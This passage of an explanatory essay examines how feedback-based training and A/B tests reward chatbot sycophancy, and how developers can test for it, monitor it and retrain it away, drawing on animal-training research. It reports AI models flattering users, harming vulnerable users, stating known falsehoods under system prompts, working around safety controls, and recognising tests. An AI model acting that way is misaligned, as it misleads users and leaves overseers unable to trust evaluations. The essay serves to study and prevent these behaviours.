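Training on thumbs-up ratings had pushed HH toward replies that people approve of, so its success in the A/B test partly showed that the training had worked. Approval counts in the chatbot's favor in such a test even if flattery produced it.

Suppose a developer tests two new versions against the current one. The table shows invented figures for the percentage-point change in the share of positive ratings.

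| Version | Gain from better answers | Gain from flattery | Gain the A/B test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| B | +1 | +3 | +4 |

The developer sees only the last column and releases B, although A gives better answers. Testing with more people wouldn't reveal where the +4 came from. A longer test would help only if users grew tired of the flattery, or were harmed by bad advice and blamed the chatbot.

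Test users had preferred HH, but people complained about it within hours. These reactions don't necessarily conflict, because average approval can rise even when a minority strongly dislikes a change, and the complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users. Flattery may also be hard to recognize in a single conversation. Someone who is told their idea is brilliant may take it as an honest opinion until they see the model say the same to everyone else.

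Developers can keep the random assignment but measure something other than approval. For example, graders could count unearned praise in replies from both groups without knowing which version wrote them. OpenAI has since measured sycophancy in replies to live users. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists a drop in sycophancy of 69% for free users and 75% for paying users with the main GPT-5 model, based on preliminary tests.

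Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to override its testers' vibe checks on the basis of automated tests and A/B results. That is fair in this case, but a company that stopped every release when a tester felt uneasy would release very little. A better response is to measure the behavior that worries the testers. If they suspect that unearned praise has risen from 10% of replies to 20%, grading about 200 replies from each version would take a few days at most and give an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

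### Meta's version 12

Version 12 of Meta's character chatbot failed in a different way. A reward model strongly preferred it, but users didn't.

Nie and colleagues tested each version for seven days, usually giving the new and old versions about 10% of traffic each. They measured engagement breadth, which is the average share of periods in which a person used the chatbot, and engagement depth, which is the average amount of use among people who used it at all.

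| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Before release, the researchers had also calculated a win rate, the share of prompts for which a reward model scores the new version's reply above the old one's. On user traffic, version 12 won 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for typical successful versions. On internal traffic, from people such as contractors and content specialists, it won only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot toward replies that the reward model could no longer score reliably.

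They now treat an unusually high win rate, or a large gap between the two rates, as a warning to stop and investigate. Their rule is to keep the win rate below 65% and aim for about 60%.

The rule is based on one failure among eight public releases, so the exact number is only a rough guide. Emoji use also rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. Nie and colleagues treat excessive emojis as a symptom of the problem, but emojis alone can't explain why version 12 failed, because version 11 was one of their most successful releases.

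The rule also does little against flattery that users enjoy. Meta discovered the failure because engagement fell, but if version 12 had learned to flatter people in a way that kept them talking, engagement would probably have risen. And a limit on each step doesn't prevent gradual drift over many versions.

Reward models go out of date as well. One that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' preferences on 72.5% of comparisons in that month's batch, but only 57.2% in the October batch. A developer who uses a reward model to evaluate new model versions therefore has to keep checking it against fresh human judgments.

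### Five tests for sycophancy

Positive feedback can't reveal a fault that users like, so the developer has to test for the fault directly. Each test needs a comparison case that a chatbot would fail by being stubborn or harsh.

In the simplest test, the developer submits the same argument three times: once with a note that the user agrees with it, once with a note that the user disagrees, and once with no opinion. A grader who can't see the notes then scores how favorable each reply is to the argument. Suppose the average scores are 7.5, 5 and 6 out of 10. Compared with the version with no opinion, the user's agreement raised the score by 1.5 points and disagreement lowered it by 1, a total difference of 2.5 points. A change of tone is fine if the assessment stays the same. For questions with a known answer, the developer can compare accuracy instead.

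Another test is to push back after a correct answer, for example by writing "I don't think that's right", and count how often the chatbot gives in. The developer should also push back after wrong answers. Suppose two chatbots each get 80 of 100 questions right at first. After pushback, the first abandons 20% of its correct answers but fixes 80% of its mistakes, and ends with 80 right. The second abandons only 5% but fixes only 10%, and ends with 78. If the developer counts only abandoned answers, the second looks much less sycophantic, but that is mostly because it rarely changes any answer, right or wrong. The developer should also score bare objections separately from reasoned ones, because giving in to a good argument is not a fault.

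To test whether a chatbot praises weak work, the developer can take a competent essay or business plan and damage it, perhaps by removing the evidence or adding a contradiction. The chatbot then reviews both versions in separate conversations, and the developer measures how much lower it rates the damaged one. Comparing the ratings matters because a chatbot that became two points harsher about everything would praise weak work less without getting better at recognizing it.

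Long conversations need their own test. The developer can ask the same question at the start of a conversation, after 20 turns and after 100. Because length alone can change the answers, the developer can use friendly messages in one set of conversations and impersonal ones in another. In August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o that fall, found GPT-5 better at recognizing mental health problems but unable to detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. Graders have to read whole conversations to find harmful patterns, because each reply may look reasonable on its own.

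The last step is to report test results separately for vulnerable users. The standard tests in the simulated-user experiment lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behavior, so test conversations need realistic signs of vulnerability, such as a message about not sleeping for days or a stored note that the user has nobody else to talk to.

Developers can automate much of this testing. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes how Anthropic runs 2,300 test sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One model plays the user and can rewind the conversation or write some of the tested model's earlier replies. Another model then scores about 30 kinds of behavior. Writing the earlier replies is useful for testing sycophancy because the audit can start with flattering replies already in the conversation and check whether the tested model stops flattering the user.

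Graders, whether models or people, also need checking. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models against a single annotator's choices, accuracy was about 59% before training and 59–60% after. On comparisons where three annotators agreed, it rose from 67% to 71%. Labels from one person can be noisy enough to hide a real change. But a developer who kept only unanimous cases would lose the borderline ones, which include many of the replies that matter for sycophancy.

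### Why a random sample hides rare harm

Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable to a fault and that half of the answers they receive are bad. If everyone else's answers are fine, the share of bad answers is

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

If a chatbot fails 2% of its users half the time, a random sample of 500 answers would contain about five bad ones, and the developer could report that 99% of answers were good. With the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025, 2% would be ten million people.

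Comparing versions in this way doesn't help much. If the previous version gave these users bad answers 10% of the time, a sample of 500 answers from that version would contain about one such bad answer. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as five against one roughly a fifth of the time. If the developer instead graded 500 answers to vulnerable users from each version, there would be about 250 bad answers from the new version and 50 from the previous one, and the change would be obvious.

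The harm could even appear as a small improvement in an A/B test. If the bad answers raised approval in this group from 80% to 95%, overall approval would rise by 0.3 percentage points.

Some groups are far smaller than 2% of users. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate as 560,000 people. A random sample of 500 users would have a 70% chance of including none of them. Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. The two figures measure different things, since most people prone to delusions are not in a crisis. But a developer who tested only on people with obvious symptoms would miss most of those at risk.

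It also makes sense to separate results by how much people use the chatbot. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may turn to chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. Either way, a rise in daily use is poor evidence that an update has been good for people.

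### Current results

The companies' own tests show considerable progress since GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* reports that in OpenAI's offline test of how common sycophancy was, GPT-4o scored 14.5, the main GPT-5 model scored 5.2 and the version that reasons before answering scored 4. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an assessment of vendors' claims, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on a set of tests called Petri. This relative figure leaves out the starting point, and a fall from 40% to 6% and a fall from 4% to 0.6% are both 85% reductions.

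In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Publishing both measures is good practice because a company that reported only sycophancy could improve its score by making the model unpleasant.

The results of an independent test are less reassuring. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists April 2026 results for a benchmark of conversations in which the user keeps up the pressure over several turns.

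| Model | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 34% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16% |

A single score can't establish whether a model is sycophantic. In this table, GPT-4o does better than GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's test showed a large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. With 100 cases, each figure has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points, but chance would rarely produce a 19-point gap. The results more likely differ because the tests measure different behavior, though GPT-5.2 is also a later model than those OpenAI compared. Llama 4 Scout has the lowest rate in this table, but in Jain and colleagues' test of personal conflicts it was sycophantic about twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

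Newer models don't improve on every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports slightly more misaligned behavior overall than in Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts that told it to say something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. A test of how the model responds to users' opinions could miss this, because the model is deferring to the business that deploys it rather than to the user. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave separate results for mental health and child safety, both comparable to those for Opus 5.

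The most serious limit on all these results is that models increasingly recognize tests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, with only modest effects on its behavior so far. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the problem has grown since then. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much.

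If a model flatters less when it suspects it is being tested, the test will understate its sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. A developer can check whether test results match real use by grading a sample of real conversations with the same criteria. If sycophancy is much more common in real use, either the model behaves differently when tested or the test doesn't represent what people ask.

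### Watching after release

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched chatbot conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. They were not yet searching for signs of psychological distress, the kind of harm the chatbot was causing. The emails that reached company leaders in March were among the first warnings of it.

Monitoring can find behavior that is too rare to show up in a test. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases of the model working around safety controls in less than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. At a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 500 outputs would have a 95% chance of containing none.

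Automatic monitoring of rare behavior also produces many false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags every harmful conversation but also 1% of harmless ones. Only about one in a hundred flagged conversations would then be harmful. People have to review the flagged conversations before the developer can estimate how common the problem is, and users' privacy limits how much the reviewers should read.

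A developer can make the comparison easier by releasing an update in stages and keeping a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for several months, because regret, dependence and bad decisions may take that long to appear. The developer would compare unearned praise and signs of distress in the two groups, as well as how often people came back.

A developer can roll back quickly if the earlier version is ready. OpenAI changed its system prompt within hours of deciding that HH was unacceptable and restored GG about a day later. Choosing which version to restore is harder, because the previous one may already have the fault, as GG did. The developer should therefore keep running current sycophancy tests on older versions to know which was the last to pass.

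After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behavior and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an optional early trial to users who want to give feedback, and explain each update's known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. It did not promise in either statement to stop training on thumbs-up ratings. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and thought that addressing sycophancy might require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

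OpenAI made some of the promised changes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, and OpenAI published sycophancy results for it. Users can now choose among several personalities. Researchers on the study with MIT had suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not act on the idea for months, partly because some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI added break reminders after reports of severe effects on some users.

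The correction also worsened results on the measures that had favored HH. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four people who saw the message. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If adding flattery improved the results of an A/B test, removing it would probably worsen them, so a developer has to decide how much approval it is willing to give up before it sees the results.

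## Withdrawing the reward and rewarding something better

A developer who knows which reward maintains a chatbot's flattery can withhold that reward (extinction), or withhold it while rewarding an alternative behavior (differential reinforcement). Researchers have long studied both procedures in animals and people, and much of that research concerns how the old behavior comes back. Unlike the habits of animals and people, a model's habits don't fade merely because nobody rewards them.

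### When the reward stops

Extinguishing a dog's jumping requires everyone the dog greets to ignore the jumping every time. According to the Merck Veterinary Manual, a dog's behavior is harder to extinguish if the reward was valuable, if it was available for a long time, or if the dog can't tell whether it has ended.

Trainers often warn that the behavior will get worse before it gets better. Behavior analysts call this temporary increase an extinction burst. Lerman and Iwata (1995), in *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment*, found a burst in 24% of 113 sets of data from the treatment of people. The figure was 36% when therapists used extinction alone and 12% when they combined it with other procedures. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the other procedures prevented bursts. However, Anselme and Güntürkün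 (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, describe laboratory findings that another source of reward can eliminate the burst and make the old behavior decline faster.

Bursts are most common when every response used to earn a reward. Anselme and Güntürkün report that animals used to going unrewarded don't show them but take longer to give up. In *Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance*, Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had people press buttons for points and then stopped awarding points. Most participants also persisted more with a button that had earned points only some of the time. An owner who pets a jumping dog now and then may therefore see no burst when she stops, but may have to hold out longer.

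Extinction also doesn't erase what the animal learned. In a classic experiment, dogs that salivated at the sound of a metronome stopped salivating once food no longer followed it, then started again after a break of minutes or hours. The old behavior can also return when the surroundings change, or after a single reward. Rats that had stopped working for cocaine began again after one injection. Anselme and Güntürkün think such relapses make sense in the wild, where a flower that has run out of nectar may later refill.

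### Rewarding an alternative

The American Animal Hospital Association's *Changing behaviors* recommends teaching the animal an alternative that it can't do at the same time as the unwanted behavior. For example, a cat that chases people's feet can learn to go to a high perch for a treat when someone enters the room. The trainer should reward the new behavior every time at first and only intermittently later, which makes it more persistent.

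The alternative can also simply be not doing the unwanted thing. *Evaluating a humane alternative to the bark collar* tested a remote device that fed dogs after periods of quiet while their owners were out. The researchers introduced the food, withdrew it and introduced it again to check whether it caused any change. Barking fell in three of five dogs.

Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues tried giving the reward on a timer, which is easier for owners. For a minute, the owner alternated between providing whatever had maintained the jumping and withholding it, ten seconds at a time, whatever the dog did, so jumping brought nothing extra. Jumping fell by 25% to 64% in three of four dogs, although chance could explain the result for one of them. In a single test five weeks after the last training session, two dogs didn't jump at all and a third jumped 71% less than before treatment. The fourth had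 hardly changed, possibly because ten seconds was too long for it to wait.

If a developer copied the timer by adding the same thumbs-up reward to every reply, the effect would be the same as dropping the signal, because training responds only to differences between scores.

In differential reinforcement, the old behavior may return when the alternative is rewarded less often, which researchers call resurgence. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* reports on people who had learned to ask for what they wanted instead of behaving destructively. When therapists rewarded the requests less often, destructive behavior resurged in 19 of 25 cases. That seems far more common than extinction bursts, but to count as a burst, destructive behavior had to exceed its highest level before treatment, whereas to count as resurgence, it only had to exceed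 its highest level in the previous stage of treatment.

Leaving the alternative behavior unrewarded in some sessions may help reduce resurgence, the return of the old behavior. *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* (Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research reduced resurgence by including equally long sessions with and without the alternative reward during treatment.

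### Why a model keeps its habits

A dog can learn that jumping no longer works once it stops being rewarded, but a chatbot's weights change only in training. Training makes flattery rarer only if flattering replies score lower than the alternatives. If the developer removes the thumbs-up reward and the other rewards don't depend on whether a reply is flattering, further training won't push the model to flatter less.

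The formula for one round of training shows how much this matters. In the earlier example, 10% of replies were flattering at first, and training with a weight of 0.6 on the user signal raised that share to 45%. Suppose the developer now drops that signal. The table compares another round of training starting from the current model with one starting from the original model, again with β = 0.1.

| What the remaining rewards favor | Flattering replies after training the current model further | Flattering replies after retraining from the original |
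|---|---|---|
| Frankness, by 0.4 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Frankness, by 0.1 | 23% | 4% |
| Neither | 45% | 10% |
| Flattery, by 0.1 | 69% | 23% |

The results in the middle column apply when the developer penalizes departures from the current, flattering model. If the developer penalizes departures from the original model instead, the formula predicts the results in the right-hand column, even when training starts from the current weights. Real training may stop well short of those results.

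Dropping the signal and training further can therefore be enough if the other rewards clearly favor frankness. If the chatbot is already harming people, restoring an earlier version is faster. Retraining is necessary when every earlier version has the same fault, or when restoring one would lose too many other improvements. The developer should then also remove example answers written by the flattering model, since reused text can pass on a habit, as it probably did with OpenAI's goblins.

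Some kinds of relapse have plausible counterparts in models, though time alone doesn't restore an old habit in a model's weights. A developer who trains away flattery in short conversations may still find it in long ones, much as an animal's behavior can return in a new place. Training on the old ratings again could restore flattery everywhere. So could a later update that rewards frank criticism less while another reward still favors praise, which would resemble resurgence. The developer should keep testing for flattery after it has declined.

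### Five changes to the reward

Developers have several ways to stop rewarding flattery without giving up user feedback altogether. The published evidence for them is uneven, and little of it measures sycophancy directly.

| Change | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the weight of the user signal | Tested | Meta lost less helpfulness with a lower weight on hearts, but didn't measure sycophancy |
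| Use the signal only to rank or select examples | Used in a product | Meta adopted this for its character chatbots, along with other changes |
| Count the signal only when a separate helpfulness score is high | Proposed | No direct test |
| Replace immediate approval with delayed outcomes | Mostly proposed | Cursor tracks whether edits stay in users' code, but this doesn't test for flattery |
| Train on warm but truthful disagreement | Proposed | Raters often prefer a well-explained correction, which is only indirect support |

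Using a signal to select examples limits how far the chatbot can exploit it, because the developer can choose only among replies that already exist. Selection can still increase the share of flattering replies, however. Suppose 10% of replies are flattering and the signal always ranks these highest. If the developer keeps the better of two replies to each request, 19% of the selected examples will be flattering (1 − 0.9²). If the developer keeps the best of eight, 57% will be flattering.

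A helpfulness threshold would count approval only for replies whose quality score is high enough. In the earlier example of the weak poem, the frank reply scored 0.7 for quality and the flattering one 0.6, but the flattering reply won when predicted approval made up 40% of the reward. With a threshold of 0.65, the flattering reply's total falls from 0.72 to 0.36, while the frank reply keeps its 0.62. With a threshold of 0.55, both replies pass and the flattering one wins again. The threshold therefore works only if flattery lowers the quality score enough for the reply to fall below it. A chatbot could also learn to write a good answer and then add a compliment, since approval would still reward the compliment.

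Delayed outcomes might reveal harm that a user couldn't see at first. A shopper may thank an assistant for a recommendation and return the product a week later. But many conversations have no later outcome to measure, and waiting gives other events time to affect the result.

The developer could teach warm disagreement with pairs of equally friendly replies, where the preferred reply corrects the user and the rejected one agrees with the user's mistake. If the rejected reply were friendlier, training might teach the model to be cold. The same model should write both replies, because differences between two models' writing can teach sycophancy, as happened with OLMo 3. Compliments would need their own pairs, since models represent praise separately from agreement.

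In a similar procedure for people, Tarbox, Tarbox and colleagues (2023), in *Kind Extinction*, had staff respond to disruptive behavior with warmth and validation while still withholding the item or escape from a task that used to follow it. The behavior fell quickly and substantially. This supports separating kindness from giving in, but the procedure would be a poor choice if warmth had been maintaining the behavior.

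### Which reactions are worth learning from

Developers can also keep a user signal but discard the least informative reactions. Kongsilp (2026) tested this in *Learning through Discernment* with small models that learned from simulated users, in 127 runs lasting up to a year. In most runs, a model with 0.6 billion weights tried to buy products in a simulated shop. It made 30 attempts a day, and each night Kongsilp trained a small set of added weights on the attempts that a judge had accepted.

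In the first experiment, only the judge varied. The model scored about 13 out of 100 on test tasks before any learning.

| How attempts qualified as lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| True outcome | 63 |
| User's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| Model's own judgment | 27 |
| Model's own judgment after hearing the user | 23 |
| No learning | 14 |

Models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then declined. Five runs in which the model also received user feedback continued for a year and ended at an average of 5. The comparison is imperfect because the model also got a second try after a failure in every condition except the one judged by the true outcome.

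Kongsilp then used a separate, fixed model to score the assistant's attempts based on the reactions of more realistic users. One version of this scoring model counted politeness as success. When the assistant failed to buy a pair of loafers, the customer said "thank you so much for trying" and left, and the scoring model gave the attempt the top score. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

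A later version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8% in the previous version. Four of five runs then reached 53 to 60 by day 14. The fifth learned from a single give-up on the first night and stayed at zero for all 60 days. It kept replaying its bad lessons and produced no successes to replace them, so restoring earlier weights would make more sense than waiting for better feedback.

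The four successful runs declined too, falling to between 9 and 22 by day 60. They gained only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the runs that used the true outcome. Their lessons were still mostly correct, and Kongsilp doesn't know why the runs declined.

A customer-service test posed a harder problem because customers couldn't see whether the agent had made the right change in the company's database. The reader understood their thanks correctly, but only 20% of the conversations it accepted had succeeded. After training on those conversations, a model with 1.7 billion weights completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training only on true successes also lowered the score, to 13%, so the failed conversations may not explain the whole decline.

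Kongsilp's rule is to trust a verdict only when the user can check the result, and to combine other reactions with verifiable evidence. A developer following it might count a thumbs-up for code the user has run, but not one for advice about a former partner's motives. This would remove much of the feedback most likely to reward flattery, but it would also leave little feedback on personal advice, so trained graders might have to supply it.

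The evidence for the rule comes from simulated users and very small models, and the shopping model learned little beyond completing a purchase. Still, early mistakes had a large effect. Of the 20 shopping runs that used a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned from any attempt.

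In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied when a user's next message helps to identify a good action. They trained customer-service models with simulated users and mainly rewarded them for completing the task successfully. They added a smaller reward for the model's actions between user messages. It was +1 if the user then confirmed something, closed the conversation or supplied requested information, −1 if the user asked for clarification, challenged the solution or changed their mind, and 0 if the reply was vague.

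The researchers compared each reaction only with reactions at the same point in other attempts at the same task, which reduces the bias from users being more approving at certain points in a conversation. If four attempts receive +1, +1, +1 and −1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the adjusted rewards are about +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. The program then multiplies these by 0.5 and adds them to the reward for the outcome.

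Across nine sets of tasks, the added reward raised the average success rate by 5.91 percentage points for a model with 8 billion weights and 10.22 points for one with 14 billion. The largest gains were in phone support, where users tried each step on their own phones and could report what happened. On one of these sets, the larger model's success rate rose from 26% to 84%. The larger model did somewhat worse on two of the three retail sets, where users couldn't see as much of the result.

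Zhao and colleagues also varied the weight in single runs of the smaller model.

| Reaction reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weight 0.1 | 36.8% |
| Weight 0.5 | 39.4% |
| Weight 0.5, attached to the wrong part of the conversation | 33.9% |
| Weight 0.5, with random reactions | 32.7% |
| Weight −0.5, which reverses the signal | 15.1% |

The extra reward helped only when it reflected real reactions to the right action. Zhao and colleagues limited its weight to 0.5 so that the verified outcome would usually outweigh it. So developers don't always need to reduce the weight of user reactions, at least when users can see what happened and another reward checks the result.

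The method could still encourage sycophancy, which the study didn't measure. A user may challenge an honest correction, and the model would then lose reward. If every attempt at a task fails, all of them get the same outcome reward, so training would reinforce whichever failure drew the best reaction. The simulator labeled its users' reactions, whereas a developer would have to infer what real users meant.

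### Marking the exact mistake

Even an accurate reward may not identify which of many actions caused a problem. Animal trainers sometimes use a clicker, which makes a short sound at the moment of the desired act to signal that food is coming. Browne's study of dogs only weakly supports using such a signal, because chance could easily explain the small advantage of an immediate beep when the food came late.

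Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more informative marker. A coding session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of available tools. With the hint, the model is less likely to choose the wrong tool. Cursor then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole session.

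Suppose the model chooses the missing tool 60% of the time without the hint and 5% with it. Training lowers the 60% toward 5%, so the model eventually avoids the mistake without the hint.

Like a click, Cursor's hint identifies a precise moment, but it marks a mistake rather than something done right, and it indicates what to do instead. The hint works only if the model can already do better when reminded. To reduce flattery, a developer could find the turn where a chatbot praised a weak business plan and insert "name the plan's most serious risk". Cursor used the method for communication style as well as coding, but it doesn't report how much the method contributed or whether it reduced flattery.

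### When users want the flattery back

Some users will miss the old behavior, as OpenAI found with GPT-5. Companies may respond by making a model more agreeable again, much as Anthropic reduced the pushback in Claude Opus 4.5.

If a company restores flattery after a wave of complaints, users may learn that complaining works and protest more the next time. *Shaping the extinction burst* reports a similar pattern in 20 rats. Researchers first gave the rats three food pellets for every response, then repeatedly stopped the food. The rats kept producing bursts of responding in later rounds if a burst brought the food back, but the bursts declined if it didn't. Restoring flattery also stops the complaints, which could reinforce the company's decision to give in. Neither effect has been measured in chatbot users or companies.

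Ratings can also put pressure on the model directly. Suppose that 5% of users want the flattery back and press thumbs-down on 20% of replies, while everyone else does so on 0.5%. If all users receive the same number of replies, that 5% will give about two thirds of the thumbs-down ratings. A developer who trained on those ratings could restore the flattery without meaning to. It would be safer to leave the ratings from the first weeks out of training and survey a random sample of users instead.

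Complaints may still identify a real fault, since a chatbot that stops flattering people can also become dismissive or moralizing. A developer should fix that. Graders can compare the old and new versions on warmth and, separately, on accuracy. If warmth has fallen, the developer can restore it while continuing to reward accurate criticism.

Comparing the reactions of existing and new users would also help. If people who never used the flattering version also find the new version cold, its manner probably needs work. If only long-time users object, they may be missing what they were used to, and their complaints may fade. A company could also offer a more affirming personality as an option, but it would also have to check its other personalities for flattery, because OpenAI's reward for one personality led the others to mention goblins too.

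## Using penalties and filters with care

A developer who has stopped rewarding flattery may still want to act against it directly, especially if the chatbot is encouraging dangerous habits. The developer can add a penalty, which gives flattering replies a negative reward, or a filter, which removes them from the training data so they aren't reinforced. Both methods rely on a grader, usually another model, to recognize flattery, and training can then favor flattery that the grader misses.

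### When punishment works on dogs

In its 2007 statement, the American Veterinary Society of Animal Behavior (AVSAB) sets three conditions for effective punishment. The owner has to punish the dog during the behavior or within a second of it, every time, and strongly enough from the start. If a dog jumps on people and the owner misses some of the jumps, those jumps still earn attention. If the owner starts gently and then gets harsher, the dog may get used to each level. Landsberg thinks few people use punishment correctly.

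Johnson and Wynne (2024), in *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods*, compared shock collars with food rewards for stopping dogs from chasing a lure, a piece of plastic that a motor pulled around a field. They randomly assigned 19 keen chasers to three groups. In one, the trainer said "banana" and gave the dog a shock when it reached the lure. In the other two, the trainer said "banana" and dropped a treat into a bowl at the starting point. All six dogs that completed the shock training stopped chasing within two sessions. None of the 11 dogs trained with food stopped chasing the moving lure.

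The six-to-zero result probably overstates the collar's advantage. The researchers had removed two other dogs that needed more than the 20 shocks their ethics committee allowed. They also kept the lure moving for the dogs trained with food, so chasing it was still rewarding, and they didn't check how much the dogs valued the treats. A developer would make a similar mistake by adding a small reward for frankness while keeping a large reward for approval.

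People often worry that punishment works only while the punisher is present. In one of Johnson and Wynne's tests, the trainer and owner walked away, and the six dogs still didn't chase. But the dogs were wearing their collars, so the test doesn't show what they would have done with the collars off. According to the paper's results section, four of the six also held back in a new field with a different lure, but according to its abstract, 67% did chase there.

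Punishment can also have a lasting effect. New Zealand requires dogs that enter kiwi habitats to undergo aversion training, in which trainers shock them for touching stuffed or frozen birds. Johnson and Wynne cite a study in which only 12.7% of 55 dogs showed any interest in the birds a year later. The testers shocked those that did, so these dogs were presumably wearing shock collars too.

### Side effects and the case for limited use

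AVSAB's 2007 statement warns that fear caused by punishment can spread to other situations. If a collar beeps before each shock, for example, the dog may come to fear alarm clocks. Punishment can also make a dog aggressive, and it doesn't teach the dog what to do instead. It can even reinforce the owner's use of force by briefly relieving the owner's anger.

The statement also warns that if an owner punishes a frightened dog for growling, the dog may stop growling but remain afraid, and later bite without warning. This is plausible, but AVSAB cites no study for it.

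Badly timed punishment seems especially stressful. Johnson and Wynne describe an experiment by Schalke and colleagues in which some beagles received shocks for approaching imitation prey and others at arbitrary moments. Cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, rose most in the dogs that couldn't predict the shocks.

In 2007, the American Veterinary Society of Animal Behavior (AVSAB) accepted punishment as a last resort. Its *Position Statement on Humane Dog Training* (2021) rejects force, pain and discomfort in all dog training, and its board reaffirmed this in 2025, according to AVSAB's *Position Statements and Handouts (for the public)*. Some of the evidence comes from observing dogs whose owners had already chosen a method. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* describes a comparison of 92 such dogs. Those trained with aversive methods showed more signs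 of stress in class, had higher cortisol afterward and behaved more "pessimistically" in a test. Dogs trained with a mixture of methods fell in between.

Such studies can't establish that the training caused the difference, since owners of difficult dogs may be more likely to choose harsh methods. AVSAB acknowledges this limitation in surveys that link aversive methods to behavior problems, but argues that the link shows the methods don't work, because otherwise the dogs would have fewer problems. That doesn't follow, because if owners use shock collars mainly on very aggressive dogs, the collars could help and still leave those dogs more aggressive than average.

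*Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars* (China, Mills and Cooper, 2020) reports a trial with 63 dogs that had problems such as not coming when called. The trial compared trainers who used shock collars, the same trainers without them, and other trainers who mainly used rewards. AVSAB reports that dogs in the collar and reward groups disobeyed equally often, and that the reward group responded faster. Critics objected that the reward group had different trainers and trained at a different time and place. *Response* (Cooper, Mills and China, 2021) defends the conclusion that the collars are unnecessary.

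Reward-based training can have side effects too. The review of judgment bias tasks describes a randomized trial in which dogs that got a treat for only 60% of correct responses became more pessimistic than dogs that got one every time.

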